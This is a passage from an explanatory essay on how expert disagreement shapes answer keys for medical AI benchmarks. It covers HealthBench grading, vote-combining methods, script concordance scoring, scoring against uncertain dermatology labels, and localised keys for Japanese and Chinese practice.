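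The result for medical ambiguity doesn't show that doctors agree on ambiguous medical questions, because the physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion, not what the patient should do. If the criterion is that the reply should admit uncertainty, two doctors who would treat the patient differently can both mark it as met. Disputes were rarest for criteria about expressing uncertainty (19.2%) and most common for those about asking for missing information (30.0%).

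The number of graders limits these findings too. Exactly two experts graded 94.1% of cases, so most disputes are one vote against one. Disagreement on 22.5% of cases could mean that every case divides the profession 87 to 13, or that 45% of cases divide it evenly and the rest do not divide it at all. A few more votes per case would usually reveal a clear majority in the first situation, but in the second, nearly half of the cases have no majority.

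No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who read the same atypical breast biopsies twice agreed with their own first reading only 53% of the time.

### Expert opinion as evidence

Expert opinion usually ranks below trials and observational studies in hierarchies of medical evidence. The Kenyan researchers Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues criticise HealthBench for relying on expert opinion for this reason in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (2025). They argue that an answer key written by physicians can turn regional habits and personal quirks into a standard, and that the problem is worse for poorer countries. HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases, and its criteria can conflict with local guidelines.

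The small effect of the individual physician suggests that personal leniency hardly affects the grading, which answers part of the objection but not the point about regional habits. If most of the panel trained in similar hospitals, they would agree on a habit that a doctor in Kisumu would reject, and the analysis would count this as agreement. The 2.4% also concerns how physicians apply criteria, not which criteria they choose to write.

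Mutisya and colleagues propose linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to criteria with stronger evidence, with exceptions for local context. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that they did not run an evaluation, so nobody knows how much their proposal would change the scores. *GAPS* (2025) similarly objects that human authors weight HealthBench's criteria without a transparent reason, and it generates its own rubrics from guidelines automatically.

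The case for expert panels is strongest where guidelines give no advice. *Do countries rely on the World Health Organization for translating research findings* examined nutritional care for people with HIV in sub-Saharan Africa. Substantial evidence supported giving several micronutrients to patients who had not yet started antiretroviral drugs. But without WHO advice, national guidelines offered none either, which left the decision to individual clinicians. People will still ask AI systems such questions, and a panel that has read the trials is a better reference standard than nothing, and probably better than a single busy clinician.

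Guidelines also depend on expert opinion. In head and neck cancer, more recommendations rest on expert consensus than on large multicentre trials, according to *Clinical practice guidelines for the treatment of squamous cell carcinoma*. The panel behind *Evidence-Based African First Aid Guidelines and Training Materials* included African medical specialists, Red Cross representatives and a medical anthropologist. They received a summary of the evidence, checked for conflicts of interest, and reworded each recommendation until everyone agreed. They then graded its strength, taking practical experience and local conditions into account. Although these recommendations still rely on expert opinion, readers can see what evidence the experts had and how firmly they held each view. A benchmark panel could adopt most of these steps.

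Guidelines also leave a gap between general advice and the individual patient. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which uses mainly Chinese guidelines, found that models recalled guidelines almost perfectly but made limited use of the evidence for particular patients. Physicians agreed least when judging this use of evidence. A key built only from guidelines would therefore be most reliable for testing guideline recall, which models already do well.

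It seems best to link a criterion to a guideline wherever a suitable one exists and to label the rest as the panel's opinion, so that users can see how much of a model's score depends on each kind. In the insulin example, the criterion on safety monitoring could have a citation, while the one on fear of needles would be labeled as opinion.

### Three ways to combine votes

Once the experts have voted, someone has to turn their votes into one entry. The simplest way is to take the majority. Suppose that three panellists judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right with probability

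*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each panellist independently has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three panellists and 94.2% with five. But if most doctors are wrong about something, a larger panel makes the answer key worse. When each panellist has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35% of the time with three panellists and 32% with five. A larger panel also helps less if the panellists learned the same mistakes.

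With adjudication, two panellists judge every case and a third decides only when they differ. If all three are right 80% of the time, the result is right in 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 89.6% of cases, the same as a three-person majority vote, but with an average of 2.32 votes per case instead of 3. An adjudicator who is right 90% of the time raises this to 92.8%. She cannot correct the 4% of cases where the first two make the same mistake, because she never sees them. An adjudicator who knows her colleagues' names or reads their arguments may defer to the more senior one, in which case her vote adds less than the calculation assumes.

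Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a third approach in 1979, which gives more weight to more reliable judges without needing to know the right answers. It is closely related to latent class analysis and works in a loop:

1. Use the majority vote as a first guess at each answer.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing their votes with those guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to judges with fewer estimated errors.
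4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

If a judge is right with probability *q* on both kinds of case, the weight of her vote is log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). Suppose a judge with *q* = 0.95 says yes and two with *q* = 0.70 say no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are 19 to (7/3)², or about 3.5 to 1, so the first judge outvotes the others. Two judges with *q* = 0.85 would outvote her.

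This is a sensible way to find careless graders, but it measures reliability by agreement with the group. A Kenyan malaria specialist on a panel of American doctors might often disagree with them because she knows more about malaria. The method would then give her judgments less weight, and the panel would lose the knowledge she was there to supply.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, criticises this whole approach for treating people as noisy sensors and their differences as error. The criticism is right about questions where values or local conditions matter. When a panellist misreads a dose by a factor of ten, however, her dissent is an error that the method should discount. An evaluator can also keep disputed cases separate from agreed ones, as *AcuityBench* (2026) does for judgements of urgency.

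Munir and colleagues also warn that people who check a machine's suggestion tend to accept it if it looks plausible. Panel members who approve criteria drafted by a language model may therefore appear to agree with each other more than if they had written their own.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Even careful majority votes can produce an inconsistent key. The 2016 definition of sepsis requires both an infection and organ damage. Suppose three clinicians assess the same patient.

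| Clinician | Infection? | Organ damage? | Sepsis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each clinician is consistent, but a majority accepts each criterion and a majority rejects the diagnosis that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the answer key includes all three majority verdicts, a model must contradict itself to get full marks.

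The evaluator can instead let the panel vote on the criteria and then apply the definition, which makes this patient's answer "sepsis". Or the panel can vote only on the diagnosis, which makes it "not sepsis". The better choice depends on which mistakes matter more. If each clinician judges each criterion correctly 80% of the time, independently, the key is right this often:

| Patient's true condition | Vote on the criteria | Vote on the diagnosis |
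|---|---|---|
| Infection and organ damage (sepsis) | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Infection only | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Voting on the criteria finds more of the patients who have sepsis than voting on the diagnosis does, but it also produces a few more false alarms. The two methods give different answers for about 10% of patients with sepsis. For conditions with published criteria, voting on the criteria also shows readers the reasons for each answer in the key. A majority diagnosis can be right even when the clinicians who voted for it were wrong about the findings.

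HealthBench's physicians grade criteria one at a time, so a majority vote on each criterion can pass a reply that every physician would reject. Suppose three physicians grade a reply on three essential criteria, and each thinks it fails a different one. Every criterion passes by two votes to one and the reply gets full marks, although none of the physicians would send it to a patient. Asking each physician for an overall verdict as well would reveal such cases.

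### What expert labels leave out

Hospitals can find out whether expert labels are good enough by trying the tools that depend on them. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 observing the radiology department of a major American hospital. They followed 23 managers, all qualified radiologists, who were considering five AI tools for reading medical images. Each tool had high reported accuracy against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations in pilot studies.

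The managers looked for explanations and came to doubt the labels. One tool estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists do this by finding the closest match in an atlas of images, but they use different atlases, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. No further test would settle which answer is right. The tool's accuracy figure therefore measured agreement with particular experts using a particular method, and this hospital's radiologists might have disagreed with those experts too.

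Lebovitz and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing "know-what", the answer an expert gives, from "know-how", the practice she uses to reach it. The breast-cancer tool read a single mammogram and labelled each suspicious region malignant or benign. A radiologist draws on many sources of information and can order an ultrasound or a biopsy if she is unsure. The label records her conclusion but not how she resolved her doubt, so a tool trained and tested on labels can score well without learning how to resolve doubt.

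The study covered one department, and results from 2019 tools are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The managers may also have judged the tools partly by how well they fitted local habits. But the weakness in the labels does not depend on the age of the tools. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023), the same researchers advise managers to look past a tool's performance reports and find out what its "ground truth" was.

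Physicians who grade written conversations face a similar restriction because they can't question the patient. A doctor in a clinic can ask whether a patient is pregnant, but a HealthBench grader has to decide without knowing, and two graders may make opposite assumptions. That would help explain why missing information led to more disagreement than medical difficulty did.

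## Scoring against the spread of expert opinion

Majority votes, adjudication and weighted votes all reduce a panel's opinions to a single answer, so the minority's view is lost. An evaluator can instead keep every vote and score AI answers against the whole distribution. This makes most sense when the experts have good reasons to differ, but an evaluator can't tell from the votes alone whether they do.

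### Ten experts and four scoring rules

Suppose ten dermatologists see the same patient with a slightly irregular mole. Six would remove it now (A), three would photograph it and look again in three months (B), and one would do nothing (C). An AI system that recommends one of these options could earn the following marks.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Script concordance (votes for the answer ÷ votes for the most popular answer) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
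| Agreement with a random expert (votes for the answer ÷ all votes) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Under all three rules, a model does best by always giving the most popular answer. The rules differ in how they score a minority answer. Under the majority rule, waiting three months scores no better than doing nothing, although three experts would wait. Script concordance gives waiting half marks. None of the rules rewards a model for mentioning that four of the ten experts disagree with its advice.

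The second and third rules also weight questions differently. Under script concordance, every question is worth up to 1 point, so a model gains as much from guessing what a narrow majority chose as from knowing something all ten experts accept. Under the random-expert rule, this question is worth at most 0.6, so disputed questions count for less.

A logarithmic score works differently, because the model has to give a probability for each option instead of choosing one. If it reports *q*A, *q*B and *q*C, its score is

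0.6 ln(*q*A) + 0.3 ln(*q*B) + 0.1 ln(*q*C)

The scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| Reported probabilities for A, B and C | Score |
|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | −0.90 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | −1.10 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | −1.26 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | Minus infinity |

A model scores best by reporting the experts' actual split. The rule discourages overconfidence, because a model that is 90% sure of the most popular answer scores worse than one that treats the answers as equally likely. But it still rewards a model for predicting expert opinion, which may be wrong. Ten votes are also a small sample, and a six-out-of-ten result is compatible with anything from about 26% to 88% of all dermatologists favouring removal. Such errors tend to average out over many questions.

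All four rules are based on vote counts and don't account for harm. Doing nothing about a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is much worse than removing a harmless mole. An evaluator who wants the score to reflect that difference has to add a penalty for dangerous advice, as many rubrics do.

### Script concordance tests

Medical educators use script concordance scoring to examine students and doctors on uncertain cases. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to build such a test. Each question gives a possible diagnosis or treatment, then a new finding. The examinee rates the effect of the finding from −2 (the diagnosis becomes very unlikely) to +2 (very likely), with 0 for no effect. Experienced doctors take the same test individually, and their answers become the scoring key. The paper recommends a panel of 10 to 20 doctors, with at least 15 for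 an important exam.

Moderate disagreement among experts is useful in this kind of scoring, although on most exams a question that splits the experts is a bad question. Questions with moderate disagreement separate experienced doctors from beginners better than unanimous ones do, but very wide disagreement is mostly noise.

Even specialists score well below 100%. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports results for 155 people, with average scores of 51.6 for students, 71.2 for residents and 76.7 for specialists. An AI system that scored 70 on that test would be close to the residents' average, although 70 may sound mediocre to someone who expects experts to score 100.

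In 2025 Liam McCoy and colleagues published a script concordance benchmark for language models, with 750 questions from ten sets of exams. They compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who are fully qualified. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
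| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models optimised for reasoning matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. All of these models are now out of date, but their order is still interesting because GPT-4o answered without extended reasoning and beat several models built to reason. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, also found that GPT-4o outperformed o1-preview, and its researchers noted that this was unlike the two models' results on other medical benchmarks.

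The reasoning models chose −2 and +2 too often and seldom identified findings that made no difference. According to ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (2025), models tried to explain irrelevant facts that experienced clinicians would quickly dismiss. This is probably due in part to overconfidence.

But the scoring rule also penalises extreme answers because credit depends on how many panellists chose exactly the same answer. Suppose six of ten panellists answer +1, three answer 0 and one answers +2. Seven of them think the finding makes the diagnosis more likely, yet a model that answers +2 gets 0.17 points, a third of the 0.5 points given to a model that answers 0.

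Human examinees could exploit this scoring method. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, reanalysed existing results and found that examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have beaten most of the people who used the scale as intended. They conclude that nobody should use this method. Random guessing, however, does not help. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, simulated it on three tests and found that it scored two standard deviations below the average examinee.

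Part of the gap between the models and the doctors may therefore come from how each group uses the scale. An evaluator could check this by merging the five answers into "less likely", "no effect" and "more likely", then rescoring both groups. The evaluator could also publish the score an examinee would get by always answering 0. Current models could be tested this way fairly easily, since *Medmarks* includes the benchmark's public questions in its open-source test suite.

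The rule also needs a large panel. *ER-Reason* (2025), an emergency medicine benchmark, used only three physicians because the work was specialised and slow. If three panellists give three different answers, script concordance scoring gives each answer full marks, so the model can most easily earn full marks on the questions where the experts disagreed most.

### Turning lists of diagnoses into a distribution

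Doctors often write a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions with the most likely first. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) shows how to score AI systems against such lists. The researchers, most of them at Google, used photographs of skin problems that dermatologists had sorted into 419 conditions. The test set had 1,949 cases, according to the companion paper *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023).

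The older method gives a condition 1 point for each list that ranks it first, ½ point for second place and ⅓ point for third, then converts the totals into shares. Suppose two of three dermatologists rank haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, first and melanoma second, while the third lists only melanoma. Haemangioma gets 1 + 1 = 2 points and melanoma gets ½ + ½ + 1 = 2, so each has a 50% share. A vote on first choices would have given haemangioma a majority and left melanoma out of the answer key.

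Previous evaluations calculated these shares but kept only the top condition as the correct answer. Stutz and colleagues object that this hides two kinds of uncertainty. Annotation uncertainty comes from unreliable labels, such as those from careless or inexperienced reviewers, and more or better reviewers would reduce it. Inherent uncertainty comes from the case itself. For example, a photograph may not show enough to tell two conditions apart, however many reviewers examine it.

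To separate unreliable labels from ambiguous cases, the researchers replaced the single set of shares with 1,000 randomly drawn sets that are plausible given the dermatologists' lists. The evaluator chooses how much to trust the dermatologists, and more trust makes the sets more alike. The labels are unreliable if the sets differ a lot, and the case is ambiguous if they all give two conditions similar shares. The AI system's adjusted accuracy is the proportion of sets whose top condition is among its suggestions, averaged over all cases.

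In one case, six dermatologists disagreed about a growth. The leading diagnoses were haemangioma and melanoma, and which one ranked first varied between draws from a statistical model. One AI system suggested three conditions, including haemangioma but not melanoma, and was right in 70% of draws under one model and 52% under another. A second system suggested both and was right in at least 99% of draws under either model. An answer key containing only haemangioma would have given both systems the same mark, even though the first had missed a possible cancer.

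At least a quarter of the test cases had substantial annotation uncertainty. Accuracy fell by several percentage points as the researchers reduced their trust in the labels. Even with trust fixed at a medium level, a system's accuracy varied by up to 4 points between the most and least favourable draws, so two systems whose conventional scores differ by 2 points could easily be equally good.

Accuracy fell much further when the researchers required a system's top two or three suggestions to be the same as the top two or three conditions in the draw, and the ranking of the four systems changed. Some of that fall reflects how strict the test is, since there are 419 conditions to choose from. Scores were generally higher when the researchers gave partial credit for overlapping lists.

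Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot fully separate unreliable labels from ambiguous cases. It uses only the dermatologists' lists, not the photographs, so an ambiguous case on which the reviewers happened to agree looks like an easy one. The researchers also discussed some of the most disputed cases with two other dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or unclear images and little of it to mistakes. Two people's impressions are weak evidence, but they are consistent with HealthBench, where physicians disagreed most when context was missing. If the two dermatologists are right, a better photograph would often improve the answer key more than another reviewer would.

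### The discrepancy ratio

A simpler approach is to compare the model's disagreement with the experts' disagreement among themselves. Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, in *Discrepancy Ratio*, proposed this in 2020 for tasks such as reading medical images. In its simplest form, the idea is

discrepancy ratio = average disagreement between the model and an expert ÷ average disagreement between two experts

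Two of the ten dermatologists, picked at random, disagree about the mole 60% of the time. A model that recommends removal disagrees with a random dermatologist 40% of the time, and dividing that by 60% gives a ratio of 0.67. Recommending the three-month wait gives 1.17, and doing nothing gives 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the model disagrees with the panel about as often as another member would.

As with the AI marking of GCSEs, a ratio below 1 does not show that the model is better than the experts, because a model can achieve it by always choosing the most popular answer. The ratio is most useful as a warning when it is well above 1, because the experts' disagreement with each other then cannot explain the model's disagreement with them.

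Researchers can calculate it only if they know which expert gave which answer. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) makes a similar comparison, leaving out one dermatologist at a time. It began with 318 cases that three dermatologists had all considered clear enough to judge. Because of how the public dataset stores their diagnoses, the researchers could reconstruct the three separate opinions for only 78 cases. Those 78 were harder than the rest, with more diagnoses per case and less confident dermatologists, so the results may not apply to ordinary cases. Dataset builders could prevent this problem by publishing each expert's answer separately, without names.

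### Covering every reasonable view

The rules so far score a recommendation or a set of probabilities, but a chatbot can also describe several views in one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the term Overton pluralism for the goal of including every reasonable answer to a question in one response. The paper calls the set of those answers the "Overton window", a term for the range of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate. It distinguishes this goal from distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as some population does.

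Evaluators need two measurements:

coverage = reasonable views in the answer ÷ all reasonable views

validity = reasonable views in the answer ÷ all views in the answer

An answer can be scored on validity, the share of its opinions that are defensible, and on coverage, the share of defensible opinions it includes. Without the validity score, a model could get full marks by listing every opinion it can think of. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that most dermatologists would remove a mole now but some would check it again in three months. Both opinions are defensible, so its validity is 100%. Its coverage is also 100% if doing nothing is unreasonable, but only 67% if doing nothing is a third defensible option. A third of the coverage score therefore depends on whether somebody judges one dermatologist's vote for doing nothing to be a defensible opinion or a mistake.

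An evaluator could accept every view that at least one expert holds, but then a single careless vote could add an error to the range of accepted views. Requiring two votes would exclude the view of a lone specialist who knows something the others do not. A second panel could judge which views are defensible, but the evaluator would have to choose that panel too. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that researchers should always state whose judgements define success. For example, a range drawn from public opinion would probably include the claim that vaccines cause autism, which a range drawn from the research would exclude.

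There is little evidence so far on how Overton windows vary between communities. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that stated both a pluralistic goal and the people it referred to. Only four concerned Overton pluralism, and all four used a general population instead of comparing countries or subgroups.

Coverage is also different from neutrality. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that OvertonScore, a metric Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues have used to measure coverage, has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. A bland answer may offend nobody because it leaves out the views people hold. But coverage doesn't measure how many experts hold each view, so an answer that gave equal space to a view outnumbered 9 to 1 would get full marks. A chatbot that describes a medical dispute should usually say roughly how the experts divide.

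In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) wanted an automated judge of how human a chatbot's replies sound, but their expert raters agreed unanimously on only about half of the replies. They therefore require the judge to match the raters where they agreed, and accept any reasonable verdict where they did not. They reject matching the exact spread of votes because a reasonable verdict might be one that no rater gave. This works well for conversational style, where two listeners can disagree without either being wrong, unlike two doctors who disagree about whether a mole is cancerous.

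### When the spread contains plain error

Scoring against the spread can therefore give a model credit for repeating experts' mistakes. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) help show how serious this could be in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*. They trained five kinds of image-recognition network to diagnose skin growths from magnified photographs, and all five misclassified the same 823 images. If each network's errors had been scattered at random, all five would have misclassified only about 0 to 3 images in common.

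Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. They did not see the dataset's labels. Fleiss' kappa, in the table, is a version of kappa for more than two judges.

| Measure | Control images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Majority diagnosis matches the label | 66.2% | 29.6% |
| Agreement with the labels (Cohen's kappa) | 0.61 | 0.08 |
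| Agreement among the dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.456 | 0.275 |

On the difficult images, the dermatologists' agreement with the labels almost disappeared, while their agreement with one another fell by only about 40%, so they must often have agreed on a wrong diagnosis. The difficult images with a majority diagnosis included 58 melanomas, and the majority diagnosed 18 of these as ordinary moles.

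Suppose four of the six dermatologists call a melanoma a mole and two recognise it. Script concordance scoring gives the wrong answer 1 point and the right one 0.5. The logarithmic score is highest for a model that assigns a 67% probability to a mole. A majority key would be worse because it would give the right answer no credit, but scoring against the spread still favours the wrong answer.

Bad labels are unlikely to explain most of the mismatch, although choosing images that every network "failed" would tend to pick out mislabelled ones, just as selecting hard questions concentrates errors in an answer key. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 difficult images, and microscopic examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of those labels.

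Pathologists make mistakes too. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), a panel of pathologists reviewed 792 suspicious growths. The panel was unanimous on 53.5% of them, but on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet spread deeper into the skin. It disagreed with the original pathologist in 14.9% of cases. The disagreement rate is probably higher for the difficult images, but it would have to be several times higher to account for a 70% mismatch.

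Poor photographs explain some of the errors. The dermatologists had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because of blur or other quality problems, and such images were more common in the difficult group. For these images, the best answer may be that nobody can tell from the picture. A key that records only how many experts guessed each condition would give that answer no credit.

The objection is therefore right about questions with a factual answer, though the spread of expert opinion is still a useful measure of doubt. A doctor who hears "probably a mole, but one chance in three of melanoma" has a reason to order a biopsy, while one who hears "mole" may send the patient home. But an evaluator should not treat a mistaken diagnosis as a legitimate minority view just because some experts share it.

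An evaluator could find out why experts split by asking for their reasons, giving them any missing information and having them vote again anonymously. If all ten dermatologists then choose removal, the first split came from ignorance or missing facts, and a single answer is appropriate. If they still divide because some worry more about a scar and others about a small risk of cancer, the spread is worth keeping.

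The same patient's case can raise both kinds of question. A biopsy may show whether a mole was a melanoma, but not whether waiting three months was reasonable given what was known at the time.

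## Answer keys fitted to a country or medical tradition

Some disagreements among experts, such as which emergency number a patient with chest pain should call, disappear once the question names a country. An answer key can account for this by recording the authority, place and date for which each answer is correct. The grader then uses the entry that fits the patient.

Fitting an answer key to a country or medical tradition works when an authority's decision makes an answer correct, as with emergency numbers, drug approvals, insurance rules and the names of categories. It does not work for questions of cause and effect, as the CDC's page on vaccines and autism showed. A drug has the same effect on a given patient in Osaka as in Chicago, even if doctors can prescribe it in only one of those cities.

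### How much of HealthBench applies to Japan

In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (2025), Hisada, Endo and colleagues machine-translated HealthBench's 5,000 conversations into Japanese. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether the conversations and their scoring criteria suited Japan.

| Gemini's label | Conversations | Scoring criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Applies directly | 4,106 | 1,956 |
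| Applies with adjustments | 716 | 2,855 |
| Does not apply | 133 | 189 |
| Total | 4,955 | 5,000 |

The first column's total is 45 short of 5,000. The second column has a bigger problem because it contains exactly 5,000 labels for HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, yet the study concludes that over 60% of the criteria need changing. Gemini apparently gave one label to each conversation's whole set of criteria, so a set of ten could count as needing adjustment because one criterion mentioned an American hotline.

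The share of individual criteria that need changing could be much lower than 61%. An average conversation has 9.7 criteria. If each needed changing with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

1 − (1 − *p*)^9.7 = 0.61

which gives *p* ≈ 9%. The true figure is probably higher, because criteria that need changing are likely to cluster in the same conversations, but these counts cannot show how much higher.

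No Japanese doctor checked the labels, and one of the study's examples is doubtful. Gemini rejected a criterion about using clobetasol, a very strong steroid, without a dermatologist's supervision, on the grounds that the drug requires a prescription in Japan. It requires one in the United States too, so any fault is in the original criterion.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.446 in Japanese and 0.479 in English. Hisada and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the criteria, which stayed in English. In one case, the model advised a person with diabetes to eat tofu and natto, and failed a criterion that listed cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. But the criterion also required advice to eat more protein to feel full. The answer did not give that advice, so it might have failed a Japanese version of the criterion too.

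### Rewriting the criteria with physicians

Hisada's group then produced JHealthBench-L, the localised answer key whose scoring arithmetic appeared at the start. Hisada and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. GPT-5.5 translated the conversations and criteria, which gave a plain translation to compare against.
2. The same model searched the web and proposed changes for Japan, citing Japanese sources.
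3. A specialist compared the versions and accepted, rewrote or deleted each criterion.
4. Two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing who had written which parts, and the remaining problems went to adjudication.

The result has 79 patient conversations and 1,022 criteria. Specialists adopted the model's proposal for 81% of the criteria and rewrote 4% from scratch. The model was good at replacing names but tended to add conditions. The physicians removed duplicates, split compound criteria and changed point values. Some of the model's mistakes were hard to spot. For example, in one criterion it named a Japanese institution that does not offer the service in question.

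About a third of the final criteria (335) contain changes specific to Japan. For example, screening through a municipality, employer or health insurer replaced an insurer's list of approved providers. Other changes fixed problems in the original HealthBench criteria. In a case about postnatal depression, those criteria gave 7 points for suggesting that the patient might split or skip a dose, and took away 10 for suggesting it without sending her to her psychiatrist first. Comparing the final criteria with the plain translation therefore measures these fixes as well as localisation.

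The average score across the 18 models rose from 0.424 to 0.451. The ranking hardly changed, with 14 of the 153 pairs of models swapping order (Kendall's tau of 0.817).

Marks on individual criteria changed more. In 44 of the cases the conversation was identical in both versions, so the researchers could grade the same answers twice. Verdicts flipped on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% of the unchanged ones, where the only cause was the grader's inconsistency. Verdicts flipped on 25.5% of the criteria adapted specifically to Japan.

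One of these cases, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, shows how the ranking could stay so stable. The patient has chest pain, and the translated key gives 9 points for telling them to call a Brazilian emergency number. None of the models' 54 answers earned those points, but 48 did under the Japanese key, which raised the score of one Claude Opus 5.5 answer from 0.51 to 0.84. A criterion that every model fails lowers every score without changing the order, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that a translated key is sound.

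Localisation matters more to a developer who wants to know whether local training has worked. The Swallow models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 trained further on Japanese text. One 8-billion-parameter version outscored the original Qwen3 by 0.048 on the plain translation and by 0.108 on the localised key. A developer who used only the translation would have seen less than half of the improvement. The difference between the keys was smaller for the 32-billion-parameter models.

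Better translation alone can also change scores. For *HealMed* (2026), medical experts corrected machine-translated questions in eight languages without adapting them to local practice. On multiple-choice and logical-inference questions, the corrections changed accuracy by an average of 4.9 percentage points in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down. So when a study compares a careful local key with a rough translation, some of the effect attributed to localisation will come from better wording.

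### A key written for Chinese practice

Chinese researchers at Alibaba wrote a new test instead of adapting HealthBench. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,500 cases, some based on real patients, that 141 physicians in China wrote or reviewed.

| | JHealthBench-L | ClinConsensus |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | HealthBench conversations | New cases from Chinese practice |
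| Cases | 79 | 2,500 |
| Criteria per case | About 13 | 30 |
| Weighting | Points, with penalties for harmful content | Every criterion counts equally, with no penalties |
| Physician time per case | About 1 hour | About 10 to 20 hours |

The physicians drew on a bank of 73 general criteria, which makes the choice of authority unusually explicit. One criterion ranks Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian, then pan-Asian, and only later those written for broader populations. A system that uses a lower-ranked source should explain why and state its limits. Other criteria discourage recommending drugs that China's regulator has not approved, or call for directing patients to the right level of hospital in the national system. Physicians used the bank as a reference when writing each case, so these rules do not apply automatically to every answer.

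The headline score gives no credit for an answer that meets fewer than ten criteria:

score = max(0, criteria met − 9) ÷ 21

An answer that meets 9 of the 30 therefore scores 0, and one that meets 16 scores 33%. Zheng and colleagues chose ten because answers written by physicians met an average of 10.2 criteria. The 11 models they tested scored between 17.8% and 32.9%. These scores are probably too low, because the automated grader was stricter than the physicians who graded the same answers. On a sample of 250 cases, it marked 37% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%.

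Equal weighting is a drawback for a local key because a model that recommends an unapproved drug may lose no more points than one that fails to explain a technical term. ClinConsensus also has no translated version to compare with, so readers cannot tell from the scores how much of a model's difficulty comes from Chinese practice and how much from the medicine being hard.

### When the user does not name a country

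A localised key helps only if the evaluator knows which country applies, and users often don't say. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested how AI systems respond when the country is missing. They wrote 60 short prompts on topics such as unemployment insurance, removed every clue to the country, and gave them to seven models in English and Mandarin. Each model answered each prompt three times in each language: with no added instruction, when told to be helpful, and when told to give a single best answer. A bilingual annotator then labelled the country assumed in each of the 2,520 responses.

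The table combines all seven models, four American and three Chinese.

| Instruction and language | United States | China | Another country | Several countries or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction, English | 24% | 4% | 1% | 72% |
| No added instruction, Chinese | 1% | 51% | 0% | 48% |
| Single best answer, English | 75% | 1% | 16% | 9% |
| Single best answer, Chinese | 2% | 53% | 1% | 43% |

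The country a model defaulted to depended more on the language of the question than on the developer's nationality. All seven models defaulted to the United States more often in English and to China more often in Chinese. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 defaulted to American rules in 43% of its English answers and none of its Chinese ones. The instruction to give one answer made the models default to the United States much more often in English, so an evaluator who adds it to make grading easier also changes the behaviour being tested.

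The prompts were bare phrases about law and public services, and real patients usually give more detail, so these percentages may not carry over to medical conversations. Inferring the country from the language is still risky. Japanese is a fairly good clue, because most speakers live in Japan, but English, Chinese and Portuguese are poor ones. For example, a Brazilian in Nagoya who describes her chest pain in Portuguese needs the Japanese emergency number.

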